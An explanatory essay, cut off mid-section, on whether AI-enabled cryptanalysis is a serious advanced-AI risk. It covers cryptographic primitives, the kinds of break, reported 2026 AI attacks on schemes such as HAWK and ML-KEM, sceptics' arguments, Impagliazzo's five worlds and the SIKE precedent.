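# Is AI-enabled cryptanalysis a serious advanced-AI risk?

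## What it would mean for AI to break cryptography

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret, show who sent it, and reveal whether anyone altered it on the way. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a cryptographic algorithm by analysing its mathematics. Only human specialists could do original cryptanalysis until AI models began to produce research-level attacks in 2026. In *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, Metz recounted how a false rumour that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA, one of the most widely used algorithms, had reached Elon Musk by late November.

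Whether AI could break cryptography, and how bad that would be, depends a good deal on the algorithm and on what counts as breaking it.

### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server share no secret, and everything they send passes through equipment that strangers control. So before sending any account details, the two machines run a short exchange called a handshake. It relies on several primitives, the basic algorithms used to build larger systems.

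One of these is a key exchange. Each machine picks a random secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both get the same result, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper sees both values but would have to work backwards from one of them to the secret behind it. The usual method, X25519, uses points on an elliptic curve, which make the value easy to compute from the secret but, as far as anyone knows, make the secret extremely hard for an ordinary computer to recover from the value.

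A large quantum computer could retrace them. Post-quantum cryptography was developed for this reason. It consists of public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist quantum ones. The main one for agreeing on keys is ML-KEM, which is based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many connections now run both X25519 and ML-KEM and mix the results, so an attacker has to defeat both. Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites, and over 65 percent of the human traffic it received in spring 2026 was post-quantum, according to heise online (*Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*). Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support ML-KEM (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

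The browser now shares a key with somebody, possibly an impostor sitting between the customer and her bank. Digital signatures let the browser check that it is talking to the bank. The bank keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The bank's server signs the handshake and presents a certificate, in which a company called a certification authority has signed a statement that this public key belongs to this web address. RSA and ECDSA (which uses elliptic curves) are the common signature algorithms, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Their lattice-based successor, ML-DSA, has only begun to appear in real systems.

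Signature algorithms work on short inputs, so the server first runs the data through a hash function, usually SHA-256 from the SHA-2 family. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, here 256 bits, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If an attacker could construct a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one would also be valid for the harmful one.

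After the handshake, the two machines switch to symmetric encryption. Both hold the same secret key, which a cipher called AES uses to scramble the account pages.

Public-key cryptography, which includes key exchange and signatures, lets strangers agree on a secret or check a signature using a published key. It needs an operation that is easy to perform and hard to reverse, but has enough mathematical structure for the legitimate parties to get a useful answer from it. Only a few areas of mathematics have supplied such an operation. AES and SHA-2 don't need that structure, so their designers could mix the data irregularly, which leaves a mathematician less to exploit.

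### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure strength in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. An algorithm with 128 bits of security takes about 2^128 operations to break. The scale is easy to misread because it is exponential. Schneier explained in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that lengthening a key by one bit adds almost no work for the defender but doubles the attacker's work.

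An attacker whose hardware performs a trillion operations a second would need about seven months for 2^64 operations and roughly 11 billion billion years for 2^128. With a million such machines, the first job would take 18 seconds, but the second would still take about 11 trillion years, some 800 times the age of the universe.

More computing power, including that of AI data centres, does very little against a 128-bit algorithm. An AI system that only guessed keys faster would therefore be harmless. To break the algorithm, it would have to find a method that avoids nearly all of the guessing.

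Mathematicians long ago found ways to attack public-key algorithms that are far quicker than trying every possible key, so a 2048-bit RSA key doesn't give 2048 bits of security. An attacker can work out an RSA private key by splitting a certain public number into its two prime factors. RSA-2048 is conventionally rated at about 112 bits, based on the best published attack. A better attack could suddenly lower that rating without any change to the keys, software or computers.

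### Why nobody can prove the algorithms secure

*Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a small example of the problem underlying RSA. Finding the prime factors of 7,990,271 takes some effort, but checking that they are 1,009 and 7,919 takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors is impractical with any published method. But nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible procedure, including those no one has thought of. It would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether problems whose answers are quick to check are always quick to solve.

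Security rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproven beliefs that particular problems have no efficient solution. Cryptographers typically prove that anyone who could defeat a scheme could also solve some well-studied problem, but they still have to assume that problem is hard. RSA lacks such a proof for factoring. Efficient factoring would defeat it, but no one has shown that an attacker has to factor. For AES, the assumption is simply that the cipher itself is hard to break. Specialists have attacked it since the United States adopted it as a standard in 2001, and they have found no practical attack on the full cipher.

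In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a message to a mailing list on post-quantum algorithms, Westerbaan (2023) wrote that cryptographers can only hope that breaking a scheme takes as much effort as they think, and that they have misjudged this before when they missed a trick. But he also wrote that a faster method may not exist, in which case no future AI will find one.

In the autumn of 2026, for example, a widely held assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave way. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. On 26 October OpenAI announced a method whose running time grows more slowly. A proof-checking program had accepted the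 argument, but outside experts had not yet reviewed it, as Enter.co reported in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic also posted a refutation. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that a simpler one had followed.

Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis as a starting point. Yet it described how fast the work grows as inputs grow, while an attacker cares about the work at one particular size. A method that is faster for large enough inputs is an asymptotic improvement, but it may well be slower than older methods at the sizes people use. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even a proof that P equals NP would matter to cryptography only so far as the resulting algorithms were efficient. A method that needed n^100 steps would count as efficient in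 theory, but it would take 2^1100 steps for an input of 2,048 bits.

### What people mean by a break

Headlines use "AI breaks encryption" for at least five different events.

The most common way cryptography breaks is through an implementation flaw, an error in the code or hardware that runs an algorithm. For example, a program might generate predictable keys or skip a check on a signature. Such a flaw can expose data even when the algorithm's mathematics is sound. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found implementation flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs call on. These flaws can endanger users immediately, and the remedy is a software update.

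A reduced-round attack is much less serious than it sounds. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds of the same operation, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The AES attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 works on seven rounds. It also needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second, so it puts nobody's data in danger. If attacks reached nine rounds and then ten, cryptographers would have reason to worry long before users did.

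A theoretical break is an attack on the real algorithm at full strength that takes less computation than the claimed security level implies, but still too much to carry out. An attack on a 128-bit cipher that took 2^110 operations would qualify, though a million of the machines described above would need about 41 million years to run it. Users are safe on the day such an attack is published, but cryptographers take it seriously because others may improve it, and the improvements could be large. During the contest that produced ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a rival candidate called SIKE turned out to be so weak that a laptop could break it in an hour.

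Some attacks need a quantum computer. Peter Shor published one against RSA and elliptic curves in 1994, but no existing machine is close to being able to carry it out. Cloudflare cited a June 2025 calculation that fewer than a million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) would be enough to break RSA-2048, down from earlier estimates of 20 million. The danger to users is deferred, except that an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a capable machine exists, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

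Anthropic's lattice result of 30 November 2026, the one behind the RSA rumour, is also asymptotic, and it needs a quantum computer. It exploits structured lattices, which are grids whose extra algebraic symmetry makes schemes such as ML-KEM efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers who assess reported breaks, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

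A practical break is an attack that someone can carry out on an algorithm as people use it, with computers and data they can obtain. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge number, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, as The Straits Times reported in *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The RSA keys in ordinary use have 2,048 bits, and the work of breaking a key grows steeply with its length. If an attack on keys of that size ran on existing clusters or supercomputers, "it would be very, very serious", Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, a CIRG member, told Metz.

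The harm to users would depend on which primitive was broken. A practical break of the key exchange would let an attacker read future connections and any past ones that someone had recorded. Forged signatures would work only from the day of the break, but they would let an attacker pose as a bank or pass off malicious code as a software update. A break of AES would expose stored files as well as traffic.

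### Four tests for a serious risk

A serious risk pathway is a route from an AI capability to large-scale damage that deserves its own place in planning. A practical break could do great harm, but that alone doesn't make AI cryptanalysis such a pathway. Four tests help decide whether it is one.

1. **How likely is it?** The event to estimate is a practical break of a widely used algorithm in which AI did a substantial part of the discovery. Weaker results count as evidence about that event.
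2. **How much damage would it do?** This turns on which primitive fails, what one attack costs to run, and who has the method. An attack that takes a month of supercomputer time per key threatens governments and banks before it threatens anyone's shopping.
3. **What does it add to attacks already available?** Cryptography has to run in software, on hardware, over networks, with people operating it, and Schneier has argued for decades that each of these brings its own vulnerabilities. If a thief can already steal the password, breaking the cipher gains him little. The break adds something where those routes are closed, or where it allows spying on a scale that they don't.
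4. **How much warning would there be?** The relevant comparison is between the time from the first credible sign to a usable attack and the time that defenders need to replace the algorithm. Replacement is slow. The American standards institute NIST opened its post-quantum contest in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024, and Cloudflare found that the minority of national regulators with a timetable for the switch generally aim for some date between 2030 and 2035. A finder who kept the method secret would give no warning at all.

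An event can score high on one test and fail another. Implementation flaws are close to certain, but attackers have exploited them for decades. A quantum attack on RSA would do enormous damage, but defenders have known about the threat since 1994. The worrying case is a practical break on ordinary computers without warning, and the dispute about that case is mostly over the first test.

Many cryptographers expect well-tested algorithms to hold and attackers with AI to target software and people instead. Others think that AI systems with superhuman mathematical ability could find fast solutions to the few problems that public-key encryption depends on, even though humans have long failed to. A third view, which Anthropic shares, is that AI cryptanalysis will mostly strengthen cryptography by exposing weak designs early and helping people build better ones.

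## Why many cryptographers doubt that AI will break well-tested algorithms

Cryptographers who expect the main algorithms to remain secure give four reasons. First, encrypted data looks like noise, so a machine that learns from patterns has nothing to learn. Second, ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, and engineers can easily make them messier. Third, mathematicians and intelligence agencies have attacked the main standards for decades and, as far as anyone knows, have failed. Fourth, most claims to have broken a major algorithm have been false or garbled. People often treat these reasons as a single argument, but AI's results in 2026 weakened some of them much more than others.

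### Nothing in the ciphertext to learn

Lance Fortnow is a theorist who studies how hard problems are for computers. His April 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?*, tried to explain why hard problems no longer seemed so hard, except in cryptography, where people want them to be hard. Computers had mastered translation, chess, go and protein folding, and had become good at the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of places.

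Fortnow's explanation was that machine learning compresses data by discarding what is random and keeping the structure. Ciphertext, the scrambled output of a cipher, should look completely random to anyone without the key, so a network that discards the randomness has nothing left. Fortnow called this only the beginnings of a theory. He had no formal version of it and still found the resilience of cryptography a mystery.

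Some cryptographers had already made more specific versions of the argument on the mailing list where Westerbaan discussed AI. In February 2023, Mike Ounsworth suggested reading "AI" as "computational statistics". Codebreakers have used statistics since Alan Turing's day, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out design principles to defeat statistical attacks. Ounsworth also noted that the human genome, where machine learning had done well, fits in 725 megabytes, while the key space of AES-256 comes to about 10^66 terabytes. He thought a network would therefore need more training examples than the Earth has atoms, unless the cipher's designers had made a serious mistake.

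Two years later Daniel Apon used the pubs of London as his example. A travelling salesman can find a short route around them because nobody placed them to make the problem hard, whereas cryptographers choose their problems to be hard. ML-KEM relies on a version of Learning With Errors, in which the solver has to recover the unknowns from many linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. School algebra would work if the answers were exact, but the small errors grow during the calculation until the result is useless. Theorists have proved that typical cases of the general problem are as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems, so an attacker can't count on getting an easy case.

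Sophie Schmieg, a Google security engineer, gave a geometric reason for doubt. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their settings a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error. This works when nearly correct guesses have small errors. But she argued that Learning With Errors is closely related to number systems that measure distance differently. In those systems, two numbers are close if a high power of a given prime divides their difference, so neighbours on the ordinary number line can be far apart. She said she would be extremely surprised if there were a hidden connection between the two kinds of distance. She didn't rule one out, but she thought a moderate increase in dimension would probably restore security.

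Experiments mostly support these doubts. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) cites two well-known attempts to train networks directly on cipher data. In 2019 Aron Gohr attacked the smallest version of Speck, a lightweight cipher with 32-bit blocks, 64-bit keys and 22 rounds. He trained a network on pairs of ciphertexts to tell whether the two inputs had differed in one particular way. A faint trace of that difference remains after a few rounds of scrambling, and the network picked up features of it that the standard method misses. Combined with a clever key search, the network broke 11 rounds in about 2^38 operations, roughly 250 times faster than the best earlier attack, which took about 2^46. This improved on human work but reached only half the rounds of a very small cipher.

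The other example is SALSA, a Meta project that in 2022 trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on samples of Learning With Errors. It recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, at most four of them ones and the rest zeros. There are only about 10.7 million ways to place four ones among 128 positions, so a laptop could try them all. A successor in 2023 recovered secrets with 350 entries and up to 60 ones. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 secret entries, about two thirds of which are typically nonzero.

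Sceptics were right about networks that learn from ciphertext, but an attacker can also study the algorithm itself. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, distinguishes "ML cryptanalysis", which trains a network on samples of plaintexts, ciphertexts and keys, from "AI cryptanalysis", in which language models analyse the algorithm and look for a way to attack it. Human specialists have always worked the second way, and it also produced Anthropic's July 2026 attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Random-looking output doesn't protect against a flaw in the design. An RSA public key, for example, looks random, but anyone who knows the algorithm knows that the key is built from two primes.

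Ounsworth expected AI-assisted research to speed up the discovery of better factoring and lattice algorithms, which was a good guess for early 2023. But he also thought that existing security proofs limited how good those algorithms could be. The proofs set no such limit, because they assume that the underlying problem is hard.

A quantum security consultant made a stronger claim in *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*. He called the idea of an AI finding a hidden pattern in RSA or AES "a category error", because AI runs on ordinary computers and can't escape their limits. But nobody knows where those limits lie. He compared a break to proving that P equals NP, but factoring could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. He also gave up most of his claim by conceding that a mathematical discovery could overturn the assumptions and that an AI might help to make it.

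### Ciphers that are easy to strengthen

Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University defended symmetric encryption on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the day after Anthropic published its July attacks. He explained that cipher designers look for operations that are quick to apply and very hard to untangle, and he doubted that many more hours of AI work would untangle them. Models might eventually do it with entirely new techniques, he wrote, but they hadn't yet shown the groundbreaking intuition this would take.

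Repeating a cipher's scrambling over many rounds makes it much more effective. Many attacks follow a statistical pattern through the cipher. Suppose a pattern has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving each round. After five rounds its chance is 1 in 10 billion, and each further round makes the attacker collect about a hundred times more data. Each extra round adds only a small, fixed delay for the defender, so adding rounds is as good a trade-off as lengthening keys.

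Schneier (2018), in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, considered a scenario in which aliens have enough mathematical theory to break every encryption algorithm. He thought they might well break public-key cryptography, because it is all number theory, but he found symmetric ciphers "so much nonlinear muddle" that he could not imagine them being broken. He proposed a variant of AES with 512-bit blocks, 512-bit keys and 128 rounds, about nine times as many as AES-256. He wrote that this cipher would stay secure until computers consist of "something other than matter and occupy something other than space", unless mathematics differs fundamentally from our current understanding of it.

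Schneier even thought that people could cope without public-key cryptography. Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, used only symmetric methods, and so did GSM mobile phones. Such systems need a central party that everyone trusts, which is a serious drawback, but they work. If symmetric ciphers failed as well, the last resort would be the one-time pad, in which both sides share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Mathematics cannot break a one-time pad, but delivering such long keys safely is hopeless for ordinary purposes.

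This seems to be the sceptics' best argument, because it applies to a brilliant mathematician as much as to a pattern-matcher, but it isn't a proof. Slide attacks, known since 1999, work against ciphers whose rounds are all identical, however many rounds they have. AES avoids them by varying its rounds, but a new kind of attack could likewise get around the calculations about surviving patterns. 128-round AES is also a thought experiment, and real systems use 10, 12 or 14 rounds.

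The argument also doesn't cover most of what a browser does before it uses AES. Longer RSA keys help against current methods, but an efficient factoring method would remove most of that advantage. For example, Schneier estimated that doubling the key length makes an attack with Shor's quantum algorithm only eight times as hard.

### Decades of failed attacks

Well-tested algorithms have an impressive track record. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) names RC4, from 1987, as the last cipher to break catastrophically, and SHA-1, from 1995, as the last hash function to suffer a big break. It reports that their successors have done better, with "barely a scratch" on AES after 25 years and SHA-2 untouched in practice. Fortnow likewise observed that no recent successful cyberattack had come from breaking the encryption.

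Researchers have found minor weaknesses in AES, and their history supports the sceptics' view. *New Attack on AES* (Schneier, 2011) discusses one attack, and a commenter there quoted the cryptographers who found it. They wrote that it needed so much computation that it did not threaten practical use "in any way". Fifteen years later, the attack still does not threaten the practical use of AES.

Green mentions a substantial amount of non-public testing by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. This testing is harder to weigh, since an agency that found a break might well not disclose it. The US government still uses AES to protect its own classified information, which is better evidence because doing so would be reckless if its codebreakers knew of a practical attack that rivals might also find.

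But failed attempts are mainly evidence about what similar people can do. If thousands of specialists have failed to factor large numbers quickly, a few more probably won't manage it next year. It is less clear whether a system that can read the entire literature and work on the problem day and night would also fail. Green thinks the human effort was smaller than it looks. He wrote that too few people have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

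Green and Saarinen both said that the attack on HAWK combined tools specialists already had. Saarinen noted that HAWK's own designers knew most of them. Nobody had put them together. This shows that experts can overlook an attack on a scheme they are actively examining for standardisation. It doesn't show that AES or RSA has a similar gap, because HAWK dates only from 2022.

The record also varies a lot between algorithms. For lattices, Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer and long-standing critic of lattice schemes, described continual advances in attacks, although he dismissed one new paper as a combination of standard methods. McEliece, a public-key scheme from 1978 that uses error-correcting codes, attracted a series of new attacks in 2026. According to Saarinen, most need more than 2^256 operations against Classic McEliece, the modern version. One of the attacks tells a McEliece public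 key apart from random data, and its discoverers conjectured a way to extend this to decrypting messages, but they hadn't been able to test the full attack. Its status was still unclear in August, and Saarinen had found no convincing evidence either way.

The argument from decades of scrutiny is therefore strongest for AES and SHA-2. RSA has been studied for even longer, but its security depends on one cleanly defined problem that a single good idea could solve. Lattice schemes have been studied for less time, and attacks on them are still improving.

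### False alarms

The best-known AI false alarm came in early 2023, when a headline claimed that AI had helped crack Kyber, the algorithm that NIST later standardised as ML-KEM. The research, by Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner, presented a side-channel attack, which exploits physical traces of a computation, much as worn keys on a keypad reveal the digits of a door code.

In this case the trace was electrical power. A chip uses slightly more power when more of its circuits switch, so its power use depends slightly on the secret data it is handling. To hide this, programmers use masking, which splits the secret into random pieces, computes on them and recombines the results at the end. An attacker can take a similar device whose key is known, train a network to link power measurements to secret bits, and then use it on the target. As Cloudflare pointed out, researchers had been applying machine learning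 to side channels since about 2010 and deep learning since 2016.

Saarinen explained on the mailing list that the researchers had attacked code they had extended themselves, and that its masking contained a bug. He wrote that one could expect to break a moderately protected implementation of any algorithm with tens of thousands of precise power measurements. Westerbaan agreed that it was fine work but not revolutionary. The attack did not exploit any weakness in Kyber's mathematics.

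Most false alarms about RSA have involved quantum computers. Early in 2023, a group of scientists claimed to have brought RSA within reach of quantum machines. According to an article that SoylentNews carried in 2024, the claim depended on a factoring method based on a 2021 analysis by the cryptographer Peter Schnorr. The method was supposed to make the effort of factoring grow only slowly with the length of the number, but critics had found no evidence in 2021 that it did. It took people a few weeks to notice that the new claim had no other support.

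In October 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers in Shanghai had found a real threat to "military-grade encryption", but didn't link to their paper. Other outlets found a different paper by the same group, about factoring with a D-Wave quantum machine, and announced that RSA was about to be broken. Accounts of that paper's result differ. SoylentNews reports a 50-bit number, while a security executive in TechTarget's *Experts slam Chinese research on quantum encryption attack* reports a 22-bit key. Anyone can factor a 22-bit number by trying the 309 primes below 2,048. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the claims "totally overblown".

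Another claim, made in March 2026, was that 5,000 qubits could break RSA-2048. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, rebutted it in *The "JVG algorithm" is crap* (2026). Shor's algorithm uses a quantum computer to calculate an enormous number of powers at once. The JVG algorithm would calculate them beforehand on an ordinary computer, which for RSA-2048 would take longer than breaking the key directly.

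Specialists make mistakes too. In June 2026 four researchers proposed an attack on HAWK whose running time would grow slowly enough to break the scheme if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size of 8 and in none of 51 at size 16, and he traced the failures to one of the assumptions. In August Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices, and three other researchers proved that it doesn't work.

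The RSA rumour of November 2026 was a different kind of confusion, which arose from Anthropic's lattice result. On 24 November Aaronson wrote in a blog comment that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at one or both of the leading laboratories. He didn't know how much to believe them, but he was "virtually certain" that the laboratories had some bombshell for cryptography. He later struck the comment through. Four days after the comment appeared, an app developer posted the RSA rumour on X, and Musk replied that he had heard it from a few people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) describes how the laboratories' silence made matters worse.

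Yet Aaronson was partly right. One of the independent researchers who reviewed that result told NPR that it was a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

Given this history, it makes sense to doubt the next headline, but less sense to conclude that nobody will ever succeed. The number of false alarms depends mainly on journalists, rumour and overconfident researchers, not on whether a fast factoring method exists. For example, the failure of the HAWK claim did not mean that HAWK was safe. Saarinen published his refutation on 5 July, and 23 days later Anthropic published a different attack on the scheme, which worked.

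Some claims are also very easy to check. An engineer named Eric Lu posted 130 digits on X and said that they divided RSA-260, an unsolved challenge number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported excitement and confusion about how he had done it, but anyone with a computer could check the factor by doing the division. Somebody who claims to have a practical attack on RSA can provide the same kind of evidence.

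### Who changed their minds in 2026

Schneier wrote on 2 June 2026 that AI was changing cybersecurity but "isn't advancing cryptography". Eight weeks later, after Anthropic's attacks and the release of a benchmark that tests language models on cryptanalysis, Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the results early but "definitely something to watch". His view had changed modestly, but he didn't take back his remarks about aliens and symmetric ciphers, and the new attacks gave him no reason to.

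Saarinen's view shifted further. In 2023 he explained why the Kyber attack was nothing unusual. In August 2026 he told a cryptanalysis workshop that the leading models had become really good and that mathematics and engineering had changed radically within a year. He also warned that nobody can reliably get very advanced work out of the models with a single prompt, and he remained sceptical on one point, that AI can't find bugs that aren't there.

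The most dramatic reaction came from Cong Ling, one of the four researchers behind the failed attack on HAWK. He wrote on 30 July that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that, in the worst case, it might break every cryptosystem humans have designed. AI had just helped to find his group's mistake and had also found a better attack.

Others saw little reason to revise their views. The consultancy site that published the "category error" article stressed in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) that the July attacks affected no deployed system. In late November several Bitcoin figures dismissed the rumours, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. Adam Back, who invented a forerunner of Bitcoin's mining system, said that the sky wasn't falling. Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin developer, expected a "nothingburger" in immediate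 practical terms, but he took it as a sign of what was to come and so wanted alternatives ready. They were right about the immediate effect, but they work on a currency that would be in serious trouble if elliptic-curve signatures failed, so their calm is weaker evidence than a disinterested cryptographer's would be.

Fortnow, Ounsworth, Apon and Schmieg made their arguments before any AI had produced a research-level attack, so they were not judging the new results.

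Green had seen the results and remained confident about symmetric ciphers. He was using the models in his own research, had watched them improve markedly over five months, and saw no evidence yet of a ceiling. His confidence didn't extend to public-key cryptography, where he saw "a lot of fertile ground for AIs to make real progress".

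## The argument that superhuman mathematicians could break public-key encryption

Green's doubts about public-key cryptography are a mild version of the larger worry that AI systems will become better mathematicians than any human and find fast solutions to the problems it relies on. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, makes this case at length. Public-key encryption depends on a handful of structured problems that nobody has proved hard, and only a few people have worked seriously on each one. Because a successful attack is easy to check, AI companies can train models to look for attacks, and those models can spend far more hours searching than the specialists have. The commentator concludes that AI has "a real shot" at showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable. Here "public-key encryption" means agreeing on a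 secret key in public, as X25519 and ML-KEM do, and does not include signatures.

The worry dates to at least February 2023, when someone posting as Doge Protocol asked the post-quantum mailing list to prepare for a few actors using AI to break cryptography. Westerbaan suggested watching ChatGPT play chess, which he found "somewhat underwhelming". After Anthropic's July 2026 attacks, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, asked whether anyone could be comfortable that strong encryption would still be safe in two years, given how often people underestimate future models. In remarks that appear in Slashdot's *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, he granted that mathematicians would call such a break impossible with current computing power.

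Scott Aaronson is the best-known theorist to share some of this worry. He told AFP that "it would be a miracle" if all of our cryptography survived AI unscathed, according to The Standard. That is a much weaker claim than the commentator's, since one broken algorithm would make it true. His November blog posts were also more careful than the headlines about them. On the 25th he predicted that some of the laboratories' advances would break encryption now in use, but he had little confidence about which kind. On the 27th he said he had specific information about a forthcoming theoretical advance that posed no imminent danger to deployed systems. Infobae reports that he distinguished this advance from rumours of more dangerous discoveries, which he felt he had to take seriously although he knew nothing concrete about them. Anthropic's lattice result, published three days later, fits his description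 of the theoretical advance.

### Why there are so few problems to choose from

A key exchange needs a mathematical structure that guarantees two different calculations give the same result. X25519, for example, depends on the fact that multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by two secret numbers gives the same result in either order.

An attacker can use the same regularity. Shor's quantum algorithm finds a hidden repeating pattern, and it breaks both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because both contain one. The AI Frontiers commentator generalises from such cases, suggesting that any structure regular enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper work it out.

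This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is patchy. The commentator lists broken schemes, but lattice schemes and McEliece have so far survived in practice. The commentator counts McEliece as nearly broken because preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key with an August attack below NIST's security thresholds. The attack's discoverers acknowledged help from AI. This appears to be the attack that Saarinen found no convincing evidence for or against.

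The surviving problems also differ, so a fast way to factor numbers wouldn't solve lattice problems. An attacker facing a browser that combines X25519 with ML-KEM would need two separate discoveries. But the two risks aren't independent, because a system good enough to make the first discovery would have a better chance than anyone before it of making the second.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Public-key encryption might fail completely while AES kept working. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described a world like this in his 1995 article "A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity", which sets out five possible worlds that differ in how the open questions about hard problems are answered. To explain them, he imagined a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. The teacher must be able to show the class that a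 correct answer exists.

- In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something close to it holds. Gauss can quickly solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check.
- In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are rare. The teacher needs about as long to find one as Gauss needs to solve it.
- In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to find, but the teacher can't produce one together with its answer. He can stump Gauss, but he has no solution to show the class.
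- In Minicrypt, the teacher can choose an answer first and compute a problem from it, and Gauss can't work backwards. Functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, called one-way functions, exist here.
- In Cryptomania, the teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem by talking aloud in front of Gauss. Both of them end up knowing the answer, and Gauss, who heard every word, doesn't. This is public-key encryption.

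Nobody has proved which world is ours. According to the commentator, most cryptographers and complexity theorists think it is one of the last two, because candidates for one-way functions are so easy to find. Almost any thorough scrambling seems to work, and it would be strange if every such scrambling could be undone. Cryptomania depends on far fewer candidates.

Minicrypt is a coherent outcome because theorists have shown how to build both symmetric encryption and digital signatures from any one-way function. The signature result is surprising because people usually class signatures with public-key methods. Leslie Lamport found a simple way to build them in the 1970s. To sign a single yes or no, the bank picks two random numbers and publishes the hash of each. Later it reveals the first number to say yes or the second to say no. Anyone can hash the revealed number and check it against the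 published hash, while a forger would have to reverse the hash. With 256 such pairs, the bank can sign a 256-bit fingerprint, though it can use each set only once. NIST's standard SLH-DSA is a more elaborate scheme of this kind without that restriction. Signatures could therefore survive in Minicrypt, even though RSA, ECDSA and ML-DSA might not.

Key exchange built from one-way functions is only weakly secure. In the 1970s Ralph Merkle proposed that one side publish a million puzzles, each taking a million steps to solve and each hiding a serial number and a key. The other side solves one at random and announces its serial number. Both sides then share the key, and an eavesdropper has to solve about half a million puzzles to find it. The attacker's work is therefore roughly the square of the users' work. For an attack to take 2^128 steps, the users would have to perform about 2^64 steps on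 every connection, which is impractical. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that no general recipe turns an arbitrary one-way function into a secure key exchange. A cleverer construction might exploit the inner workings of a particular function, but nobody has found one that avoids adding the kind of structure that Minicrypt lacks.

The commentator's boldest claim is doubtful because of how much an AI would have to do to prove that we live in Minicrypt. It would have to prove that one-way functions exist, which would also settle P versus NP, and then find a way to defeat every possible key exchange, including ones that nobody has invented. The second part alone would be a huge result. An attacker doesn't need such a proof and only has to break the few schemes that people use, which requires much less of AI. The commentator also argues, more modestly, that frequent enough attacks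 on particular algorithms could make public-key encryption unusable in practice, because NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to reach most systems. Strangers would then have to meet or rely on a trusted intermediary to hand out keys.

### SIKE, which passed years of review

SIKE is the best precedent for the sudden collapse of a public-key scheme. Its secret was a path between two elliptic curves, made up of many small steps called isogenies. The underlying scheme dated from 2011, and SIKE entered NIST's contest in 2017. In July 2022, NIST kept it on for a fourth round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians in Leuven, published an attack they had developed without AI. It recovered the secret key in about an hour on one ordinary computer.

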